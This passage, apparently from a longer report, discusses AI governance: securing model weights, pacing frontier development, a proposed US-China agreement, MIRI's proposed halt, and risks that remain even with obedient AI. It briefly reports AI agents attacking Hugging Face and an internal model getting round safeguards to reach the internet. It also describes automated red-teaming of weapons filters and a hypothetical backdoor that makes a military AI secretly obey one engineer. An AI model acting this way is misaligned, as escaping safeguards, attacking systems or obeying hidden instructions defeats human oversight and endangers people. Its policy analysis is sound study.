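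Users have reasons to want open models too. In a draft paper, ekr (2026) points out that anyone who uses a company's hosted model must send that company their data and trust the answers. The paper calls for trusted developers to offer both hosted models and models whose weights anyone can download.

Clymer and colleagues grant that spreading AI more widely can strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. They are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They recommend restricting access only to AI that could rapidly improve until it could cause an extreme catastrophe, and only until society has shown that it can withstand such attacks. That limit seems reasonable, because a leaked model of this kind could keep getting more dangerous and nobody could take it back.

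Security can also limit the power of the people in charge. Anthropic's policy recommends controls on what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with the most capable models. Such controls would make it harder for a company's leaders to secretly use its AI for their own ends, provided someone independent could check that the controls worked.

Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether the protections are any good. A company can guard its weights and still let evaluators in. They can test a model inside a secure building without being able to copy it, and METR's weeks at Anthropic show that a company can give outsiders a close look at its work. It is harder to settle who decides what evaluators may publish, since a company can cite security to hide whatever embarrasses it.

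Guarding the weights also has limits. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the ideas and techniques that improve AI, which exist in documents, code and people's heads. A spy might learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and a rival with enough computing power could then catch up without stealing a model.

### Two years of preparation

In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that most of the practices they recommended would take more than two years to prepare. A company that started immediately would have finished after April 2027, but Anthropic had probably passed the automation threshold by autumn 2026. Level 5 would take longer. Thiergart and colleagues hope that by 2028 or 2029 a company will be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That could be a year or two after the date when Anthropic thinks its AI might fully automate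 research.

AI may shorten some of this work. Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways past its biological weapons filters and compared it with people who had competed for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months. Similar tools might find weaknesses in a company's security just as quickly.

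But AI can't speed up the construction of a secure building much, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop new security features. If AI can automate research before the building and the security features are ready, the company will have to either accept a higher risk of theft or hold back its most capable AI until both are in place.

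## Enough time, and agreements not to race

A company that holds back its best AI until its security is ready may lose ground to rivals that don't wait. It wouldn't have to hold back if safety work could keep up with AI progress, but some of the people closest to the work doubt it can. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

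Proposals for gaining time range from a two-week wait after training each new model to a worldwide halt with no fixed end.

### When delay helps

A delay helps only if safety research gets further than it otherwise would have by the time AI reaches a given level of capability. Suppose AI will be able to take over in 12 months, and safety researchers need 24 months at their present speed to prepare. If capability and safety research both slow to half speed, the dangerous AI arrives in 24 months and the safety work is still only half done. If only capability research slows to half speed, the safety researchers finish in time.

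A badly timed pause can slow safety work too, because researchers learn a lot from studying strong models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense for this reason. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. For much the same reason, Greenblatt and Larsen want a company to save its lead for a late pause.

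A halt on training can also lead to a sudden jump in capability once it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power companies have for running models grows 2.5-fold a year. If computing power for training grew as fast and chip factories kept working through a two-year halt, developers would resume with about six times as much as before. They might then pass through several levels of capability too quickly to study any of them. An agreement meant to last for years therefore has to cover chips as well as training.

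### Pacing by law or choice

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

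The pressure they described is a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each gains by going faster whatever the others do, so they all race unless something binds them all to slow down.

Pacing is a smaller request than pausing. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off.

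Amodei came out for pacing in September. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same misalignment but more ability could take over the entire internet. In November he proposed five principles for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes them as follows, and says they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

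1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test the models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
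5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The embedded evaluators would do most of the checking, because someone with an employee's access could find out which models a company's researchers are using, while an outsider can see when a model is released but not how it is used internally before then. Anthropic has already let in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted. He is also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because a company can then proceed by building safer technology.

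### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, the company won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but staff can still use it for safety and security.

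An example shows roughly how much such a wait slows progress. If a model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research, a company can build six models in a row in 236 days without any wait, with the sixth taking less than four days. A 14-day wait raises the total to about 268 days, adding about a month, and a 75-day wait raises it to about 364 days, adding about four months. Neither adds as much as six full waits, because the previous model continues doing research during each wait.

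These delays are modest, but they favour safety work because safety researchers can use each new model before anyone else. How much this helps depends on whether the company has enough people and computing power ready to use the head start. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says the delay did not follow an incident and that the company used it to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

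The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is nowhere near enough. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing about 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85, whereas he himself wants to stop the car. His comparison implies a very different policy from Eth's, because Häggström's driver may already be a few metres from the edge, while Eth's needs only to avoid accelerating recklessly.

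Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and it is by the standards of the race. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers didn't slow down too, the four months that a 75-day wait adds in the example would use up between a third and two thirds of such a lead.

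A company could also get around a waiting period by exploiting its definitions. It might divide one large improvement into several small ones, so that no model was "significantly more capable" than the last. It might also keep training a model that was already useful, so that the wait never began. Evaluators could report such tricks, but only if the law let them publish their findings or at least take them to a regulator.

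### From voluntary promises to law

When sixteen developers signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, many people hoped that voluntary promises would do much to prevent a race. Developers published safety frameworks, but these rarely specify how much risk is too much, and Anthropic now makes its strictest recommendations conditional on other developers following them too.

Companies have delayed important models in 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got round safeguards and reached the internet. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6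 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Incidents or government decisions caused these delays, rather than limits the companies had set themselves in advance.

Anthropic's delay to January is closer to what people hoped for in 2024. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, getting other companies to adopt those standards does not justify also encouraging them to race towards superintelligence.

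Voluntary pacing also leaves the decision with people who profit from speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Some critics suspect that calls to slow down are a business strategy. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares.

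David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. In September Sacks had told the companies they were free to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, should discipline them (Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026)).

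The charge has some force. A rule that slows every company at the frontier equally helps keep the leader in front, and a newcomer would face expensive tests just as it became a serious rival. But the rules would not apply to smaller developers, and Amodei does not ask for protection from lawsuits. He wants companies that failed to take reasonable care to be unable to use compliance with the law as a defence, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

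Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest harms. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does, and nobody could sue it after human extinction. So the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a company that expects to gain a trillion dollars from a gamble with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The stronger part of Sacks's objection concerns who writes the rules, and Congress could address it by taking advice from people who don't work for the leading companies.

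American states have done most of the work of regulating AI so far, but this may change. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House of Representatives, said in September that regulating it would be a top priority for a new Democratic majority, and the party won that majority in November.

### A verified deal with China

No American law can slow down developers in China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the proposal that Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap supplements, would address this with a treaty. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

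The proposal assumes that each government will cheat if it can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two sides could still reach a deal:

- They take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in places where the United States or China has great influence.
- They locate existing chips through sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
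- They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's. Monitoring devices, which would take a year or two to develop, would show what the chips were doing.

Several companies would keep training AI, with open research, under a shared limit on capability that both countries raised at the same rate. They would hold capability at about the level of the best human experts for several years and use those systems to work on alignment, which would give safety research far more labour than it gets in a race. During that time, people would keep the systems in closely guarded data centres, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor them.

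China might accept an agreement not to race because it faces many of the same dangers and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The argument for the United States to accept is that racing might end in a disaster that a narrow lead couldn't prevent.

The remaining 1.5% of chips limit how long the deal can last. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with its hidden chips, but this depends heavily on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. If the hidden project could use methods that became three times as efficient every year, then after just under four years, 1.5% of a country's chips could do what all of them could have done at the start. Open research would let outsiders check claims about safety, but it could also give the hidden project these methods, so the parties might have to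 keep some discoveries secret.

Spies and inspectors would be looking for the hidden project all this time. If they had an independent 30% chance of finding it each year, it would have less than a 3% chance of staying secret for ten years. The chance of staying secret would actually be higher, because whatever hides a project well one year might also hide it the next. Still, cheating becomes less attractive the longer a hidden project needs.

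Politics might end the deal sooner. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. This is why *AI 2040* has the parties aim to finish within about a decade rather than go as slowly as possible.

In the scenario, America also has unusually wise leaders. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned this and asked why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. If the government took over the companies, a treaty might be easier to enforce because there would be fewer parties to monitor. But the independent developers who were supposed to check one another's work would then have the same employer.

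### Where the talks stand

The U.S. and China held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After a state visit that month, they announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet again by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement calls the talks an AI dialogue. In both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

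In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without trying to define it. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

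An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's escaped agents attacked the other's computers, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. A deal like the one in *AI 2040* would need inspections, a limit on capability and an agreed count of chips, and neither government has announced any of these. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared danger but expected competition to continue.

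The United States also tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei favours such controls alongside talks. The controls may give China a reason to bargain, because a country that is falling behind gains most from an agreement that keeps both sides level. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose chips American inspectors would find harder to trace.

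### MIRI's proposal to halt

MIRI doesn't think ten years of careful progress would be safe, because it doubts that people can use strong AI to solve alignment before that AI becomes dangerous. It wants countries to stop developing more capable AI until they have shown that development can continue safely.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher compare this with other ways governments might respond. They could leave companies largely alone, as in the Light-Touch scenario. The United States could run a national project to try to reach superintelligence first, which would keep the race going and give one government immense power if it succeeded. Countries could instead threaten to sabotage one another's projects, which might slow AI down but could also start a war. Barnett and Scher prefer an "Off Switch", in which governments first build the legal and technical means to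 stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them. In July, the employees requested something close to that first step, though many of them might never want to use those means for a complete halt.

In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, probably about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored group couldn't easily break the training limit.

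Better methods would gradually undermine a limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after five years the permitted amount would achieve what once took 243 times as much. The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The research restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but RAND's work on algorithmic secrets shows how easily people can pass on an idea in a short conversation, so the parties would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

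The agreement has no fixed end, because nobody knows how long people would need to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically enhanced geniuses to help, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If progress depends on children not yet born, the halt would have to continue for decades. That is much longer than the Iran agreement lasted, and it gives cheap hardware and leaked ideas far more time to spread.

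A halt would also leave existing models in use. According to the draft, it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but further progress could weaken it. Since then, AI has become able to do much of the research that the agreement is meant to restrict, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

The greatest obstacle to a halt is that few governments want one. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed one. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. A verified worldwide halt would address the worry about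 authoritarian states, since they would have to stop too, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks the verification would fail.

### Who holds the power to enforce

Governments strong enough to stop dangerous AI would have a lot of power over everyone else. Under *AI 2040*, two countries would control the supply of advanced chips, and others would join as observers with little say. Under MIRI's agreement, officials would decide which research people may do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might require a military strike on an illegal data centre as a last resort. A government could use the same powers against political opponents or commercial rivals.

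Supporters can reply that a race also concentrates power, and may do so without any inspectors. *AI 2040* would have the United States and China audit each other and would make the resulting AI available to people in every country. MIRI's proposal would prevent any government from obtaining a superintelligence it could use to rule. These protections are real, but both depend on the two countries continuing to distrust each other. If their leaders chose to share control and keep everyone else out, the inspections would help them do it.

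Amodei's law would create less power of this kind, because it would cover only one country's frontier companies. For the same reason, it would do the least about rivals abroad.

### The lives lost by waiting

Delay would also postpone any benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI takeover, focuses on this harm from delay in his 2026 paper. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, not to Russian roulette.

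His simplest calculation supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and people face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, building it now increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This startling result depends on the 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

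Building it now or never are not the only options, and Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400), and *s* the rate at which safety work shrinks the remaining risk. In a simple version of his model, waiting increases life expectancy for as long as the risk is above

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

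For a risk that starts at 50%, this gives the following waits:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Build once the risk is below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when safety work makes slow but steady progress. If it makes almost none, waiting adds little safety, and people die in the meantime. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and longer if people value the near future more than the distant future. For many assumptions, he recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which resembles Greenblatt and Larsen's advice about when to use a lead. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

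Häggström finds the leaning towards speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper leaves out much that he and MIRI care about. It counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. If their lives count too, extinction is far worse than the deaths of eight billion people, and a long delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Bostrom reached that conclusion in a 2003 paper.

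A ten-year delay could be justified even if we count only people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die between 2030 and 2040, or nearly 8% of those now living. Even if superintelligence could have saved all of them from the first day, the delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it cut the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. Counting only lives, someone who puts that chance at 50% and expects ten years of safety work to halve it should be willing to wait, while someone who puts it at 5% should not.

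Waiting would do less harm if weaker AI could deliver many of the benefits in the meantime. Under *AI 2040*, AI at the level of top human experts would work on medicine for years before anyone built superintelligence, and the plan's supporters hope for cures for cancer by 2035. MIRI's limits would keep today's models in use but rule out those stronger systems, so patients would wait longer under a complete halt.

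## Dangers that remain if AI systems obey

Even if people get the extra time and researchers learn to make every AI system do exactly what its owner wants, AI could still help to cause a catastrophe. Such systems would not scheme or sabotage safety research, so they would easily meet Hobbhahn's condition about scheming. But some owners want terrible things, and owners with ordinary wishes can do great harm by competing with one another.

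In this thought experiment, a model's owner is whoever has the final say over it. The owner of a chatbot on a company's servers is the company, so the chatbot will refuse to design a weapon if the company has told it to refuse. If anyone can download a model, the owner is whoever downloads it.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak groups the ways AI could turn out very badly into five overlapping categories: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power in a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" of many smaller failures. Perfect obedience would prevent only the loss of control.

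### Biological and cyber attacks

An obedient AI gives expert help to people who lack the skill to carry out an attack alone. It also helps people defend against such attacks. Barak expects defenders to gain more than attackers in computer security, but he is less sure about biology.

Much software is insecure because a security flaw costs its developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then the cost often falls on others. The typesetting program TeX is nearly free of bugs because its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. Few companies could afford to do that. But if AI makes writing code almost free, they will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. A hospital that can't pay for security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI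 sooner, so the first years could be bad even if defenders eventually win.

He also suggests that people could protect many different systems by securing one layer of AI that those systems all share. This would be efficient, but a flaw in that layer could expose all of them at once.

A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and a way to spread the pathogen without getting caught. These obstacles help explain why biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare while cyberattacks are common. Barak thinks biological weapons may be the type where lack of knowledge is the greatest barrier, since many people could obtain everything else required. Defence is also slower than in computing, because nobody can vaccinate a million people overnight the way a company can update the software on a million computers.

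The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infected. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single release could kill most people on Earth without substantial preparations, such as stockpiles of protective suits.

The danger grows with the number of people who could carry out an attack. Suppose each person who is able and willing to try has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding each year. The yearly chance of at least one successful attack is then about 1% with ten such people and 63% with a thousand.

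A company can keep this number down by having its models refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring users. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model. The officer may as well try if the worst outcome is a refusal, but could be deterred by the fear that monitoring will expose the whole plan. Neither measure works on a model the attacker has downloaded. Because open models keep improving, Barak sees refusals mainly as a way to gain time for other defences, including early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

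Even if AI systems obey, avoiding catastrophe therefore also requires these defences to work before the ability to attack spreads. If open models matched a closed model's biological skills after nine months, and a detection network took three years to build, people would be exposed for over two years unless work on the network had started early.

It is harder to see how an attack would kill everyone. People live in scattered places and varied conditions, and governments can take drastic steps, as they did against COVID-19. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that any claim that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail. For most attacks, nobody has explained this, though a pathogen that lay dormant while it spread worldwide would defeat some of these protections.

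### A seizure of power by a few people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may desert or refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with an obedient automated army and civil service would no longer depend on them. Barak has written about a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI tax officials who would pursue a government's opponents and never leak, blow the whistle or resign.

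Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 100 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The plan then has a 13% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five officials, that chance rises to 90%.

In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. A head of state might order AI systems to seize power, or an engineer might hide instructions in a military AI so that it secretly obeyed the engineer while the army believed it was under army control. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if robots could rapidly build more robots, a leading AI company might create a new armed force.

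One possible safeguard is to train AI to refuse to take part in a coup. Barak values good character in AI but thinks this defence is doomed to fail. He wouldn't want an AI to decide for itself to leak classified information, even for a cause he supported. An AI in a secure military facility would know little about the outside world, so it might not recognise that its task was part of a coup. Armies would also press for models that rarely refuse.

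These arguments work better against AI that takes dramatic action than against AI that declines to help. For instance, an AI would need far less independence to follow a rule against helping to arrest legislators than to decide to leak documents. But such a rule would stop only the crudest plots, and someone would have to prevent the plotters from removing it.

Barak puts more trust in oversight. An AI monitor could read far more documents than any human inspector, and its operators could show it secrets and erase its memory afterwards. Courts, legislatures and the press would need strong AI of their own, because a government acting at AI speed could otherwise finish before anyone reviewed its actions. Avoiding this danger requires that someone independent can see and stop anyone's orders to the most powerful AI.

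At present a coup would face serious obstacles. Armies still consist mostly of people, several companies have similarly capable models, and voters can remove a government that serves only the owners of AI. Barak thinks a "permanent underclass" would be untenable while democracy lasts, partly because dislike of AI unites voters across parties. These protections would weaken if governments automated their armies or one company gained a large lead.

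They also do little about power shifting between countries. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that authoritarian governments might also expand their industry faster by reinvesting more of what they produce or ignoring environmental rules. Barak wants the United States and its allies to respond by adding computing power and energy supply. That might preserve their lead, but it would also give China another reason to race.

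### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it, as in Shah's example of an economy gradually handed over to AI. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the fact that economies and governments depend on human work and thought. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them reasonably content. If AI replaces their labour, the government has less need to do so. Culture may change too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because people with less money have less political influence, which in turn makes it harder for them to get money.

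*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with states funded by oil, such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, which therefore depend less on their citizens' work. The paper exaggerates when it describes most citizens of such countries as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it has remained one. Norway's example fits the paper's advice to tax the use of AI now, while governments still have a reason to listen to voters.

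Obedient AI wouldn't necessarily prevent a catastrophe, because most of its owners will be companies and governments, not individuals. An AI that faithfully serves a company may help it operate without people.

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed objection. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that they will still own capital, such as shares and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied AI workers may keep their pay low, and governments can tax those wages. So people would remain rich as a group.

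Even if AI systems obey, most people might lose power. For example, a worker might earn $50,000 a year in wages and $2,000 from savings, while an investor earns $1 million a year from capital. If wages disappear and returns on capital rise tenfold, the worker gets $20,000 and the investor gets $10 million, so the investor's income goes from about 19 times the worker's to 500 times. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people. Davidson doubts that those few would lose it too, because the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

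Davidson also describes a version of the story in which the leaders do lose control. About 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete, and whoever gives AI the most freedom gains an advantage. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, stop caring about the distant future and choose AI products that don't bother them with warnings. In this version, the AI is slightly misaligned, but some of this could happen with obedient AI too, since an owner who doesn't want bad news can order the AI not to give any.

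The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline leave out people's resistance. They describe changes that reinforce one another, but few that provoke strikes, new laws or a change of government. Jedlička also warns that fear of AI could cause a crisis before AI does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Still, a slow process gives people time to object, and Davidson thinks they could deal with many of the problems as they appear, with AI's help.

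Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment a major danger even if humanity survives the other risks from AI, and he knows of no good solution. People might notice the problem and still be unable to agree on who should give up an advantage first.

People can rely on AI without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, judges reliance by its effects, such as whether it distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really their own. Similarly, a country could let AI run its railways for ever and lose nothing important, provided its citizens could change the arrangement. People need to keep some power over their institutions that doesn't depend on their labour. That could include votes that count, a share in the ownership of AI and the practical ability to replace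 a system they dislike.

### War over the lead

A country that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power may prefer to fight while it still can. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss two forms of this danger. In "Thucydides' Trap", a leading power attacks before a rising one overtakes it. In the other, a country strikes first because it expects its rivals to develop missile defences that would make its own missiles useless.

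*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic of nuclear deterrence in a formula. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. A first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *D*, the damage from retaliation, is 100 and the cost of attacking is negligible, victory would have to be worth 900 to make a strike with a 10% chance of success worthwhile. If AI raised the chance to 90%, for example by finding hidden missiles, a victory worth just over 11 would be enough.

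The paper argues that a race to build AI as capable as people lacks even this protection. A country attacked with nuclear weapons may be able to strike back, but the winner of an AI race may dominate the loser in every field. Obedient AI makes this worse because the winner could rely on it to follow orders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

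Governments may be much less sure of all this than the theorists. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether advanced AI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could increase the pressure to strike, but it could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a distant and unclear danger. The second effect seems stronger for now, because starting a war with a nuclear power would certainly bring heavy losses, and nobody knows whether the rival's AI project would have succeeded.

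*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for restraint, reassurance and resilience over a strategy in which great powers threaten to attack one another's AI projects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading country could convince its rivals that it won't use AI to dominate them. This reassurance might be needed only temporarily, because rivals could catch up or find other sources of strength. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster regardless of who leads in AI, partly by preparing for an enemy's new AI weapons.

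Most of these proposals require that a country that falls behind have good reason to think it will survive. This condition would be hard to meet, because anything that made the leading country's promise believable, such as inspections or limits on its strongest systems, would also reduce its lead.

### Many smaller failures

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, no single cause will explain it. No country that entered the First World War intended to fight a four-year war, but alliances, fears and one assassination together led to one.

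In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from general use. Only AI companies and security agencies still have the best systems. China, alarmed by rumours about these systems, starts a secret project of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes first.

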